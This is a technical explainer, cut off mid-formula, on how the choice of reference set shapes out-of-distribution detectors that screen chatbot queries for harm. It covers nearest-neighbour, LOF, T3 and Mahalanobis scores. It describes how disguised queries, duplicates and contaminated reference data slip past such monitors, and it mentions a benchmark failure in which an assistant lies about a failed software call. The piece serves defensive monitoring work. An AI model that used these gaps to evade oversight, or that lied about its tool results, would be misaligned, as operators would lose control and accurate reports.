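# Choosing the reference distribution for out-of-distribution detection of user queries

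## How a novelty detector screens user queries

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs from outside the population for which a system's developers prepared it. In a language-model service such as a chatbot, the inputs are users' queries. The reference distribution is the whole population of queries that the service's operator chooses to treat as normal, and the reference set is a stored sample from it. A novelty detector compares each incoming query with the reference set and flags the query if it is too far from the queries in that set. The choice of reference set largely determines which queries the detector flags.

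Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the idea behind novelty detection to a 1969 definition of an outlier as an observation that appears to "deviate markedly from other members of the sample in which it occurs". They point out that the definition doesn't specify how to measure deviation or how much of it is "marked". Because the definition is relative to a sample, the same query can be ordinary for one service and an outlier for another. They also distinguish novelty detection, which assumes a sample of normal examples only, from anomaly detection, which allows for a few abnormal ones among them, and from OOD detection in the narrow sense, which works alongside a classifier that sorts normal inputs into several known classes. Researchers still use the names interchangeably, and most recent papers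 on language models use "OOD" for all of them.

### From text to action

Suppose a health insurer runs a chatbot that answers questions about its policies, and a customer types "Does my plan cover new glasses?" An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the question into a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. Encoders tend to place texts with similar meanings close together. The insurer has already run the same encoder on its reference set, say 10,000 earlier questions, and stored the results. The detector then computes a novelty score, a single number that measures how far the new vector lies from the stored ones. The score rises as a query looks less like the reference set.

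One simple score is the distance from the new query's vector to the k-th closest stored vector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) uses this score on images, after scaling every vector to length 1. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2(1 − c), where c is the cosine of the angle between them, so the distance runs from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite directions). In an invented example with k = 10, if the tenth-closest stored question has a cosine of 0.92 with the glasses question, the score is √0.16 = 0.4. A query whose tenth-closest stored question has a cosine of only 0.5 scores 1.0. With a threshold of 0.7, the detector passes the glasses question and flags the other query.

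In symbols, the detector flags a query q when

s(φ(q), R) > t

where φ is the encoder, R the set of embeddings of the reference queries, s the scoring formula and t the threshold. The operator chooses all four.

The encoder determines which differences between texts show up as distance. *Text-ADBench* (2025), a benchmark for anomaly detection in text, pairs a range of encoders with a range of detectors, and the results vary with the encoder. It also includes a method without embeddings, in which a language model is shown some normal samples and asked for an anomaly score, but the embedding methods did clearly better on most tasks. An operator can also take the encoder from inside a language model. In *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) used the activations of one hidden layer, with 200 safe prompts as the reference set, and scored each new prompt by its angle to the main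 direction of those activations. Harmful prompts had larger angles than safe ones in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, but smaller angles in Qwen2.5-0.5B. A score that grew with the angle would have worked only for the first model, so Llorente-Saguer scored deviation in either direction. This is a single-author preprint on small models, but it suggests that an operator cannot change the encoder and leave the rest of the detector as it was.

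For the threshold, an operator needs only normal queries. Sun and colleagues set theirs so that a high share of normal inputs, such as 95%, passes. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, write the same rule from the side of the alarms: choose t so that

P(S(q) > t) = α for normal q

where S(q) is the score and α is the share of normal queries that the operator is willing to flag. Their main results use α = 0.01. With 1,000 normal queries to hand, that means a threshold that ten of them exceed. These queries should form a calibration set that the operator keeps out of the reference set, because a query that is already in the reference set has itself as its nearest neighbour, at distance zero, and looks more familiar than a new query would.

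The operator must still decide what to do with a flagged query. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, leaves this decision to the customer in the filtering interface described in *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, which returns a score between 0 and 1 for each check. The mildest action is to log the query and answer it as usual. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends such a detect-only mode for testing whether a filter works before it blocks anything. The operator can also send the query to a human reviewer, or restrict the answer, which *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) calls a more conservative fallback. Anthropic's *building safeguards for claude* describes restrictions triggered by a harm classifier rather than a novelty score. When the classifier flags a possible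 request for spam or malware, the company can add to the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's text. In a narrow set of cases, the company stops the model from responding at all. An operator may well want two thresholds, a low one for logging and a high one for refusal.

### Unfamiliar, out of scope, harmful

How severe the action should be depends on what a flag means. Three questions are easily confused here: whether the query is unlike the reference set, whether it is outside what the product is for, and whether answering it would do harm. If the insurer's chatbot has a reference set of past questions in English, three queries to it show that these questions can have different answers.

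| Query | Unfamiliar? | Out of scope? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Je, bima yangu inalipia miwani?" (Swahili: "Does my insurance pay for glasses?") | Yes | No | No |
| "Write me a Python program that sorts a list." | Not if customers often ask for code and the insurer kept those queries | Yes | No |
| "How do I claim for an appointment that never happened?" | Probably not | Not by its topic | Yes |

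The novelty score is relevant only to the first column. The detector is most likely to flag the Swahili question, although it is exactly the kind of question the chatbot is meant to answer. The fraud question will probably pass because its wording and subject resemble those of many honest questions about claims.

Whether a query is in scope depends on what the operator has promised to do. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) defined an out-of-scope query as one that matches none of the requests an assistant supports. Their dataset covers 150 kinds of supported request, and the classifiers they tested sorted those well but had trouble recognising queries that belonged to none of them. For language models, in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) call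 a prompt off-topic if it is irrelevant to the domain or scope in the system prompt, such as a request for Python code sent to a healthcare policy chatbot. They distinguish these prompts from attempts to obtain harmful content, but note that a benign off-topic prompt can still create a compliance risk. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes an assistant in a clinical research platform, meant to answer questions about configuration and documentation. If a user asks it for a diagnosis, even a correct answer may breach regulatory limits.

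Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, make the strongest case for treating scope as a safety matter in its own right: an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless query is, they argue, no longer under its operator's control. Their experiments also show how easily a user can dress an out-of-scope query in familiar clothes. They rewrote exam questions so that each looked on its surface like a request that the assistant should handle, while the question inside stayed the same. Qwen-3 235B, a large open model, refused 99.32% of the plain English versions and 28.70% of the disguised ones. The figures concern the model's own refusals, but in the paper's plots of the embeddings the disguised queries also move towards the in-scope ones, which is bad news for a detector that relies on distance. (Readers of that paper should know that its "OOD" stands for "out-of-domain", meaning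 out of scope.)

How familiarity relates to harm also depends on what goes into the reference data. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) counts 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts as in-distribution, because both kinds are common in ordinary language, and reserves "out-of-distribution" for jailbreaks, which are prompts that users contort to get past a model's safety training. A request for help with a crime can therefore be in-distribution for that system. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector, T3, that uses safe prompts as the reference distribution and treats everything outside it, including off-topic queries, as potentially harmful. That is a legitimate policy, but it uses one number to answer all three questions, so it treats the Swahili customer's query as potentially harmful.

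### Guard models and novelty detectors

Most operators who want to stop harmful queries use a guard model, a classifier trained on conversations that people or other models have labelled safe or unsafe. Current guards include Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 for general moderation, PolicyGuard and DynaGuard for violations of a written policy, and AgentDoG for the records of multi-step agents. *UniGuard* (2026) compares its own guard with all five. Feng and colleagues distinguish guard models, which test whether a query is safe, from OOD detectors, which test whether anything like it has come up before. An OOD detector therefore needs only a sample of normal queries, with no examples of harm.

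Operators want such a detector because labels arrive late. Someone has to think of a new kind of misuse, and others have to notice it and collect examples, before a guard model can be trained on them. Ganguly and colleagues note that an attacker needs only one form of prompt that the guard's training data do not cover, while the defender has to keep adding new forms to those data. The fraud question above is written entirely in natural language, so they go too far in claiming that adversarial prompts are out-of-distribution by definition because they must depart from natural language to work. The claim may hold for prompts full of encodings and strange role-play.

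Feng and colleagues built the MOOD benchmark to test how guard models handle unforeseen failures, withholding seven kinds of failure from the training data. At a threshold that flagged 1% of normal safe conversations, their guard model flagged 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the kind it had trained on, but an average of 31.3% across the seven withheld kinds. (The paper's average of 38.8% includes the kind from training.) *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) suggests a milder problem. When whole risk topics were left out of training, its guard did about as well on the missing topic as after full training in three of four cases. The results are compatible because a request about a new harmful topic still resembles other harmful requests, whereas several of the MOOD failures, such as an assistant that lies about a failed software call, resemble nothing in the training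 data. The case for novelty detection is therefore stronger when misuse takes a new form than when only its subject is new.

The two tools overlap somewhat. Hendrycks and colleagues train their detectors on a large auxiliary collection of outliers, different from those used in testing, and *AdaptiveGuard* includes known jailbreaks in its training. Normal examples may also be unavailable, since a service has no user queries before launch, as Chua and colleagues observe.

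### Measuring a detector

To test a detector, evaluators run it on queries whose true nature they know. Take harmful queries as the positive class. A true positive (TP) is then a harmful query that the detector flags, a false negative (FN) a harmful query that it passes, a false positive (FP) a harmless query that it flags, and a true negative (TN) a harmless query that it passes. The usual measures follow:

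- Recall, or the true positive rate, is TP / (TP + FN): the share of harmful queries that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is FP / (FP + TN): the share of harmless queries that it flags.
- Precision is TP / (TP + FP): the share of flagged queries that are harmful.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (which plots recall against the FPR over all thresholds), equals the chance that a random harmful query scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5.
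- FPR@95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where recall reaches 95%.

Unlike the other measures, precision depends on how common harmful queries are. Suppose 100 of 100,000 queries are harmful, and a detector has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 1%. It flags 90 harmful queries and 999 harmless ones, so its precision is about 8%. If 10,000 of the queries were harmful, the same detector would flag 9,000 harmful queries and 900 harmless ones, for a precision of 91%. Hendrycks and colleagues tested with one outlier to every five normal examples. Reviewers at a service where misuse is rare would see far more false alarms than the precision from such a test would imply.

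AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it needs no threshold, but for the same reason it is a poor guide to how a detector performs at any one threshold. If four harmless queries score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and two harmful ones score 0.5 and 0.9, the harmful query has the higher score in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. But at a threshold of 0.8, the detector misses one of the two harmful queries. Chua and colleagues report a real case in which off-topic prompts were the positive class. A cosine-similarity rule and a nearest-neighbour rule had almost the same AUROC, 0.89 and 0.90, but at the thresholds used their recall was 0.42 and 0.63.

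Evaluators can calculate FPR@95 only if they have harmful examples to set the threshold for 95% recall, and an operator has none for new misuse. Feng and colleagues instead measure recall at a fixed FPR, which is closer to practice. Even then, the FPR holds only for the population on which the operator measured it. Feng and colleagues added a distance-based detector to their guard model and set the threshold for 1% false positives on normal conversations, but the combination flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili.

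These definitions do not always carry over to the image literature, where papers still disagree about which class is positive. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) said that authors must specify this. Hendrycks and colleagues count outliers as positive, and Ganguly and colleagues count harmful prompts, so in both papers a false positive is a false alarm. But *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counts normal images as positive, so a false positive is a missed outlier. Its "FPR at 95% TPR" is the share of outliers that the detector accepts as normal when it correctly accepts 95% of normal images. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines the measure in the same way. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution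 detection* (2021) uses the label "TPR95" for the share of outliers caught at 5% false alarms.

AUROC is the same whichever class counts as positive, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged. FPR figures need to be converted. Sun and colleagues, who also count normal images as positive, report an average "FPR95" of 29.15% for nearest-neighbour distance and 37.94% for Mahalanobis distance (distance from the mean of the reference set, scaled by the set's spread) on one standard image benchmark. In the terms used above, both detectors flag 5% of normal images and catch 70.85% and 62.06% of the outliers, respectively.

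## How nearest-neighbour scores depend on the reference set

A nearest-neighbour detector scores a new query using only the few reference queries closest to it, without fitting a model to the reference set. An operator can therefore often predict how adding or removing reference queries will change the scores.

### The algorithm, k and n

Sun and colleagues took their embeddings from the last layer before the output of an image classifier. The insurer's example follows the same procedure with a text encoder instead. The detector scales the new query's embedding and the n stored embeddings to length 1, then uses r_k, the distance from the query to its k-th nearest stored embedding, as the novelty score.

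On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the detector missed about 38% of outliers with the scaling and about 99% without it. Before scaling, normal images tended to have longer vectors than outliers, so two normal images could lie far apart just because both vectors were long.

Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k between 1 and 5,000. The values that worked best on validation data were 50 for CIFAR-10 (50,000 small images in ten classes), 200 for CIFAR-100 (as many images in 100 classes) and 1,000 for ImageNet. They also tested a random 1% of the ImageNet reference set, reducing k in proportion from 1,000 to 10. The share of outliers caught at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 61.5% to 60.8%. With a classifier trained in a more ordinary way, it rose from 45.3% to 45.7%. Searching the full set took about 10.5 milliseconds per image, against 7.0 for the sample, so speed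 is not much of a reason to keep a reference set small. But the hundredfold cut barely changed detection, so a large set may not have much benefit either.

### Distance and density

The answer comes from the relation between distance and density. Let p(x) be the density of the reference distribution at a point x, which is roughly the share of normal queries per unit of volume around x. A ball of radius r in d dimensions has volume V·r^d, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. If the density is about constant inside the ball, the ball contains about

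n · p(x) · V · r^d

reference queries. The k-th nearest neighbour lies at the radius where this count reaches k. Setting the count equal to k and solving for the radius gives

r_k = (k / (n V p(x)))^(1/d)

Sun and colleagues use the same relation in reverse, to estimate density from distance. Their exponent uses one dimension fewer than the embedding has coordinates, because vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere. In practice d should be smaller still, because insurance questions do not vary freely in all 1,024 coordinates of a typical embedding. The relevant value is the effective dimension, the number of independent directions in which the embeddings near x vary. It differs between encoders and between collections of queries. The value of 50 in the examples below is an assumption.

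In the formula, k and n appear only as the ratio k/n. Using 1% of the data and 1% of k leaves the expected distance where it was, which fits the ImageNet result. The exponent 1/d also makes the distance very insensitive to density when d is large:

| Effective dimension | Distance in a topic with 1/50 of the density | Distance after doubling n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +607% | −29% |
| 10 | +48% | −6.7% |
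| 50 | +8.1% | −1.4% |
| 200 | +2.0% | −0.3% |

Suppose a question about glasses has a score of 0.40, the distance to its tenth-closest neighbour among the insurer's 10,000 reference questions. Questions about hearing aids have one fiftieth the density, so in dimension d = 50 a hearing-aid question scores about 0.43. If the insurer doubles the reference set to 20,000 without changing the mix, the glasses question's score falls from 0.40 to 0.394. To halve the original score, the insurer would need 2^50 (about a million billion) times as many reference questions.

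The formula doesn't apply when a topic is missing from the reference set, because there is almost no density around the query. The score is then the distance from the query to the nearest topic that is present. In the earlier example, a query on a missing topic scored 1.0, which is 150% more than the glasses question, while a query on the rare topic scored only 8% more. In high dimension, then, which topics are present matters more than their proportions. If the reference set has 60% billing questions when the true share is 40%, the difference probably matters little.

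This conclusion depends on the threshold, because a rare topic that passes at a loose threshold may be flagged at a tight one. If most normal scores fall between 0.38 and 0.41 and the operator sets the threshold at 0.42, the detector passes the glasses question and flags the hearing-aid question, although their scores differ only slightly.

Sun and colleagues also prove that flagging by r_k gives the same decisions as the best possible classifier built on the estimated density. The proof assumes that outliers are equally likely anywhere outside the dense region of normal data. Harmful queries are not spread like that. The insurer's fraud question, for example, sits in the middle of the honest ones. The density estimate also has an error with two parts, one that shrinks like 1/√k as k grows and another that shrinks like (k/n)^(1/d) as k/n falls. With k/n = 0.001 and d = 50, (k/n)^(1/d) is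 still 0.87. No operator's reference set will approach the limit that the theorem describes, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

### Adding a missing topic

Suppose the insurer's reference set is entirely in English, and k = 10. A new Swahili question lies 1.0 from its tenth-closest English question, while any two Swahili questions are at most 0.50 apart. The insurer now adds m Swahili questions to the reference set. As long as m is below 10, the new question's tenth-closest neighbour is still an English one. Applying the formula to each language separately, with d = 50, gives roughly these scores:

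| Swahili questions added (m) | Score of a new Swahili question |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 |

The first nine additions barely change the score, the tenth nearly halves it, and the next 990 have little further effect. With a threshold of 0.7, the detector flags every Swahili question until there are ten in the reference set and passes them from then on. A Gaussian score has no such step, because each added example shifts the mean and the spread a little. Real topics are less compact than this one, so ten Swahili questions about glasses may not lower the score of a Swahili question about hospital bills. The ten have to lie near the query, not merely share a label with it.

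This makes k the number of nearby examples needed for a kind of query to count as normal, and an operator who has no outliers to tune k on can choose it on that basis. With k fixed, a larger reference set helps by including enough examples of rare, isolated topics. Suppose such a topic makes up 1% of traffic. A random sample of 1,000 queries will contain about ten examples of it, with a 46% chance of fewer than ten. In a sample of 2,000, that chance is about 0.5%. The extra thousand queries hardly change the distances within common topics. If the operator doubles k along with n, as Sun and colleagues' scaling would suggest, most of the benefit disappears, because an isolated topic then has to exceed the same share of the reference set as before.

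Duplicates of a single message can supply all k neighbours. Suppose a monitoring script sends the chatbot the same test message every minute. With k set to 10, ten copies in the reference set are enough to make any query close to that message score as normal, even though only one source ever sent it. The operator should remove exact and near duplicates before relying on k. Removing them distorts the proportions of the topics, but this does little harm because the proportions barely affect the distances.

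Contamination works in the same way. Suppose a log of a million queries contains 500 fraud requests of one unusual kind, and the insurer samples 10,000 queries from it as the reference set. The sample will contain about five of these requests. With k = 1, one is enough to let similar requests through, and the chance of drawing at least one is over 99%. With k = 10, it takes ten, and the chance of drawing at least that many is about 3%. A larger k therefore protects against stray harmful queries, but an equally isolated legitimate topic with 500 queries in the log also has only about a 3% chance of being let through. Changing k cannot separate the two, so someone has to check the queries in the small clusters.

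When contamination is widespread, changing the scoring formula doesn't help. Ganguly and colleagues used a dataset of paired chat assistant responses, with the responses human raters preferred as the reference set and the rejected ones as outliers. The preferred responses already contained a lot of profanity, and the cosine similarity between preferred and rejected responses was above 0.95, a distance of less than 0.32. Every method they tried, including their own, had an AUROC of about 0.5.

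The step at m = k occurs because the score uses only the k-th distance. A detector can instead average the distances to all k nearest neighbours. In the Swahili example, five added questions would then lower the score to about 0.75, halfway down. A few reference examples would therefore partly lower the scores of similar queries, whether those examples cover a rare topic or are stray harmful queries. Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, analyse a family of scores that average in this way and derive error rates for samples that already contain anomalies. In Sun and colleagues' image tests, the average and the k-th distance performed about equally well, so an operator can choose between them according to whether a sudden or a gradual change is easier to manage.

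### Allowing for local density

The hearing-aid question in the example scored higher than the glasses question only because its topic was sparser. Local outlier factor, or LOF, which Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues introduced in 2000, corrects for this by comparing a point's distance with the distances that are usual in its neighbourhood. In simplified form,

LOF(x) ≈ r_k(x) / (the average r_k of x's k nearest neighbours)

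A value near 1 means that x is about as isolated as its neighbours. The glasses question has a value of 0.40 / 0.40 = 1, and the hearing-aid question has 0.43 / 0.43 = 1. Before the insurer adds other Swahili questions, the Swahili question has a value of 1.0 / 0.40 = 2.5, so it still stands out.

Local normalisation also changes what happens as the insurer adds examples. With five Swahili questions in the reference set and k = 10, each of the five has a large r_k, close to 1.0, because it also has fewer than ten close neighbours. The average in the denominator rises to about 0.70, and the ratio for a new Swahili question falls to about 1.4. With nine Swahili questions, the ratio is close to 1. A sparse topic therefore scores as normal before it has k members, and so does a sparse group of contaminating queries. Duplicates can have the opposite effect. If the reference set contains 20 copies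 of one message, each copy has its tenth neighbour at distance zero, and a customer who changes one word of the message can get an enormous ratio because the denominator is close to zero. LOF therefore needs a deduplicated reference set even more than plain distance does.

Sun and colleagues compared LOF with plain distance to the k-th nearest neighbour on CIFAR-10, using the same embeddings. At a 5% false-alarm rate, LOF detected 59.9% of outliers and plain distance detected 88.9%. LOF did fairly clearly worse, but CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so the test contained little of the unevenness that LOF is meant to correct, whereas query logs are much less even.

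### T3 and the other queries in the batch

T3, the detector by Ganguly and colleagues that uses safe prompts as its reference distribution, also accounts for local density. It draws a ball around each reference query that reaches to that query's k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. It also draws a ball around each incoming query that reaches to that query's k-th nearest neighbour among the others in its batch, the group of b incoming queries that T3 scores together. T3 computes four measures from these balls. Two are named "precision" and "recall" but are unrelated to a detector's precision and recall, so they carry the prefix "T3" here.

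| Measure | Value for one query | Expected value for a normal query in a normal batch |
|---|---|---|
| T3-precision | 1 if the query is inside at least one reference ball, otherwise 0 | Approaches 1 as n grows |
| T3-density | Number of reference balls that contain the query, divided by k·n | 1/n |
| T3-recall | Share of reference queries inside the query's own ball | k/b |
| T3-coverage | 1 if at least one reference query is inside the query's own ball, otherwise 0 | At most 1 − (1 − k/b)^n |

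T3 computes the four measures with three different encoders, giving twelve numbers per query. It then learns which combinations of these numbers are typical of safe queries, using either a Gaussian mixture (a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions) or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal examples. A query's novelty score rises as its combination becomes less typical. Ganguly and colleagues obtain the values for safe queries by splitting the reference set in half and scoring one half against the other, so that no query is its own neighbour.

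Contamination affects T3-precision in the opposite way from the k-th distance. If the English reference set contains a single Swahili question, that question's tenth neighbour is about 1.0 away, so its ball has a radius of about 1.0 and covers every other Swahili question. Any new Swahili question then gets a T3-precision of 1. T3-density partly corrects for this, because the new question falls inside only one ball, while a normal query falls inside k balls on average. Ganguly and colleagues also tried replacing the balls with ellipsoids shaped to the spread of the neighbouring points, but in high dimension the ellipsoids became so elongated that the results were close to chance.

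T3-recall and T3-coverage, the measures that depend on the batch, contribute most to detection. On four benchmarks of harmful text, Ganguly and colleagues report an FPR@95 of 0.1% to 1.6% with all four measures, 0.1% to 3.9% without T3-precision and T3-density, and 21% to 35% without T3-recall and T3-coverage. The increase after removing the two batch measures is large enough to matter, but the absolute figures need some caution. On RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that can lead a model into toxic language, the full detector has an FPR@95 of 1.6% in this comparison but at least 16.7% in the paper's main results, and Ganguly and colleagues do not explain the difference.

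The result's meaning for a live service depends on the makeup of the test batches. Ganguly and colleagues took the harmful texts from one benchmark at a time, up to 10,000 in the toxicity tests, and the harmless ones from a held-out part of their safe collection. They do not state whether harmful and harmless texts shared a batch when T3 computed the measures. Either way, each harmful text probably had many similar texts from the same benchmark around it. A hateful tweet in a batch with thousands of others has close neighbours there, so its ball is small and contains no reference queries, and its T3-recall and T3-coverage are zero.

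If a batch contains a single harmful query, its nearest neighbours in the batch are all normal queries some distance away, so its ball has to be large enough to reach them. But the reference queries come from the same population as those neighbours, so they are just as likely to lie within that distance. The chance that any given reference query falls inside the ball is therefore k/b, the same as for an ordinary query. Ganguly and colleagues use this symmetry to prove the value k/b, and their proof does not depend on where the query lies. The Swahili question, the glasses question and a page of random characters thus all have the same expected T3-recall if each is the only unusual query in its batch. The same reasoning holds for T3-coverage.

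At a service where one query in 1,000 is harmful, a harmful query in a batch of 32 has about a 3% chance of sharing the batch with another. T3-recall and T3-coverage would therefore be uninformative for nearly all harmful queries, and if queries arrive one at a time, there is no batch to compute them from. Scoring each query alongside a fixed set of stored normal queries would not help, because a harmful query would still be the only one in its batch. An operator who scores single queries should expect results closer to the 21% to 35% than to the 0.1% to 1.6%. The batch measures are better suited to finding bursts, such as many accounts sending variants of one new attack on the same day, which the operator could look for by running T3 over a day's traffic at once.

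Batch size also matters. Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into vLLM, software for serving language models, with a reference set of 1,000 safe prompts and batches of 32 requests. If T3 learns its normal values from two halves of 500 and k is 5 (an assumed value), the expected T3-recall of a normal query is 1% in training and 16% in a live batch of 32. An ordinary query could therefore look abnormal just because fewer others arrived with it. Ganguly and colleagues report that this live version slowed generation by at most 6%, but they don't report its accuracy.

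They also tested how many reference examples T3 needs. With 500 safe prompts, the version with the one-class support vector machine already had a high AUROC on most benchmarks, and with about 1,000 the AUROC reached roughly 0.90. Their main experiments used about 40,000. The distance formula predicts a curve like this, since at d = 50 and fixed k, increasing the set from 1,000 to 40,000 examples shortens distances by only 7%. However, the smaller sets were samples of the same general collection of instructions, and the test was whether T3 could separate such instructions from hate speech, jailbreaks and similar text. An operator can conclude that 1,000 examples are enough to find the main body of normal traffic, but whether they are enough for a topic that makes up 1% of that traffic depends on k, as the earlier calculation shows.

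### The same reference set with another encoder

Changing the encoder can change which reference examples are nearest to a query. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) compares two encoders using the same reference set, 414 harmless questions about images that made up four-fifths of a dataset. The test queries were the other fifth and three collections of jailbreaks, and the score was based on the three nearest neighbours. The AUROC was 0.964 with activations from layer 16 of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and 0.887 with embeddings from FLAVA, a general-purpose encoder for images and text. The gap was widest on MM-SafetyBench, where harmful requests come with matching images (0.952 against 0.855), and narrowest on JailbreakV-28K (0.983 against 0.950).

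The paper's explanation is that LLaVA's hidden layers already contain safety signals from the training of its underlying language model, which a general-purpose encoder lacks. This is plausible, but the test cannot establish it, because all the harmless queries came from one dataset and an encoder could do well by recognising that dataset's style. Still, the same 414 examples made a good detector with LLaVA's hidden layers and a mediocre one with the general-purpose encoder.

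Using a larger encoder may not improve detection. Ganguly and colleagues repeated their toxicity tests with embedding models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, to check whether their usual small encoders had put rival methods at a disadvantage. T3 still did better than the rivals, but much worse than before. On OffensEval, a set of offensive tweets, the FPR@95 of T3's support-vector version was 2.0% with the three small encoders, 41.1% with the 4-billion model and 39.8% with the 8-billion model. They do not state whether the large model replaced all three small ones, so part of the loss may come from using one encoder instead of three. They conclude that T3's advantage does not come from the choice of encoder. This is a fair conclusion about T3 and its rivals, but an operator who switched to a larger encoder because of it could see twenty times as many false alarms.

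An encoder's training affects detection, as does its size. Sun and colleagues trained the same image network once with the standard classification objective and once with contrastive learning, which explicitly pulls images of the same class together and pushes other classes away. At a 5% false-alarm rate, contrastive training raised the share of outliers caught from 70.9% to 88.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 45.3% to 61.5% on ImageNet. These gains are far larger than any they got from enlarging the reference set. Tighter clusters of normal examples leave wider gaps between them, and a nearest-neighbour detector finds outliers in those gaps.

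A language model produces a separate vector for each token (a word or part of a word), so an operator who uses one as the encoder also has to reduce these vectors to one. Mean pooling averages them. If a 500-token prompt contains a 20-token harmful request, those 20 tokens make up 4% of the average, and the prompt may end up close to whatever the other 480 are about. The alternative is to take only the last token's vector, which the model computes from everything that came before it. In the vision-language experiments, the last token gave better results than the mean of all tokens or the last five. Those experiments used scores that also draw on known harmful examples, so the advantage may differ for plain distance to a reference set.

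The choice of layer matters too. To find the best one, the same researchers compared pairs of nearly identical prompts, one harmless and one harmful, and measured how far apart each layer placed them. Middle layers did best, around layers 14 to 16 in LLaVA and 20 to 22 in Qwen2.5-VL, another vision-language model. An operator would have to repeat the search for each new model, and would need some harmful prompts to do it. The last token's vector also reflects the system prompt as well as the user's query, so an operator who edits the system prompt has to run the whole reference set through the model again to update the stored vectors.

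## How Gaussian and likelihood scores depend on the reference set

A nearest-neighbour detector has to keep every reference embedding, since any of them may be the closest to the next query. A Gaussian detector keeps only their mean and covariance, which describe where the reference queries lie and how widely they spread in each direction. Every reference query therefore slightly affects every score, even for queries far away from it. Perplexity, a likelihood score, doesn't use embeddings, and its reference set is the language model's training text.

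### Mahalanobis distance

Suppose the operator has n reference embeddings x_1, …, x_n with d coordinates each. Their mean and covariance matrix are

μ = (x_1 + … + x_n) / n

C = the average of (x_i − μ)(x_i − μ)ᵀ over the n embeddings

The diagonal of C contains the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries show how pairs of coordinates vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a query x is

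D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)

The inverse matrix C⁻¹ converts each deviation into units of the reference set's spread in that direction. For example, if embeddings had only two coordinates, they might vary independently with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.02. Two queries that each differ from the mean by 0.06, one only in the first coordinate and the other only in the second, are at the same plain (Euclidean) distance from it. The first has D = 0.6, which is unremarkable, while the second has D = 3.

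If the reference embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution, the density at x is proportional to exp(−D²/2), so a large distance means a low density. For a query from this distribution, each direction adds 1 to D² on average, so an embedding with 1,024 coordinates has an average D² of 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45.

On 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, Ganguly and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.944 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.733 with Euclidean distance. Some or all of this gap could be an artefact if they also estimated the mean and covariance from the same 10,000 safe texts. The estimated covariance reflects chance features of the texts used to fit it, so those texts look more normal than new ones from the same population. For ideal Gaussian data with n = 10,000 texts and d = 1,024 dimensions, the average squared Mahalanobis distance (D²) is 1,024 for the texts used in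 fitting and about 1,141 for new safe texts. That difference alone would separate the two groups of safe texts with an AUROC of about 0.96.

The paper's benchmark tests, which used held-out safe texts, gave much lower figures. On six collections of toxic and hateful text, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.73, and nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.84.

The same effect can make a threshold too low. If the operator in the ideal example chose a threshold that 1% of the fitted queries exceed, the detector would flag about 60% of new normal queries. So a Gaussian detector needs a separate calibration set too.

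### Shrinkage when examples are few

This inflation grows quickly as n falls towards d. With d = 1,024, the average D² of a new normal query is about twice that of a query used to fit C when n = 2,000, and about 15 times when n = 1,100. When n ≤ d, C has no inverse, because n points can vary in at most n − 1 directions.

In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) measured how much the size of the reference set matters for a chatbot with only a few examples of each kind of request. They trained RoBERTa, a language model, on five examples of each kind (60 in total) from ROSTD, a dataset of requests to a digital assistant. With the covariance computed from those 60 examples, the AUROC was 0.85. Computing it from about 30,000 examples instead, without retraining the model, raised the AUROC to 0.99. Sixty examples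 were therefore enough to train a useful encoder but too few to estimate the covariance well. Most of the gain came with the first 400 examples, even though the embeddings have 768 coordinates, probably because they vary mainly in a smaller number of directions.

When C has no inverse, software can substitute a pseudoinverse, which gives zero weight to any direction in which the reference set never varied. This works badly for detection because a Swahili question may differ from a reference set of 60 English ones mainly in those directions, and the pseudoinverse would ignore those differences.

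Shrinkage avoids the problem by mixing C with a simpler matrix:

C_shrunk = (1 − α) C + α v I

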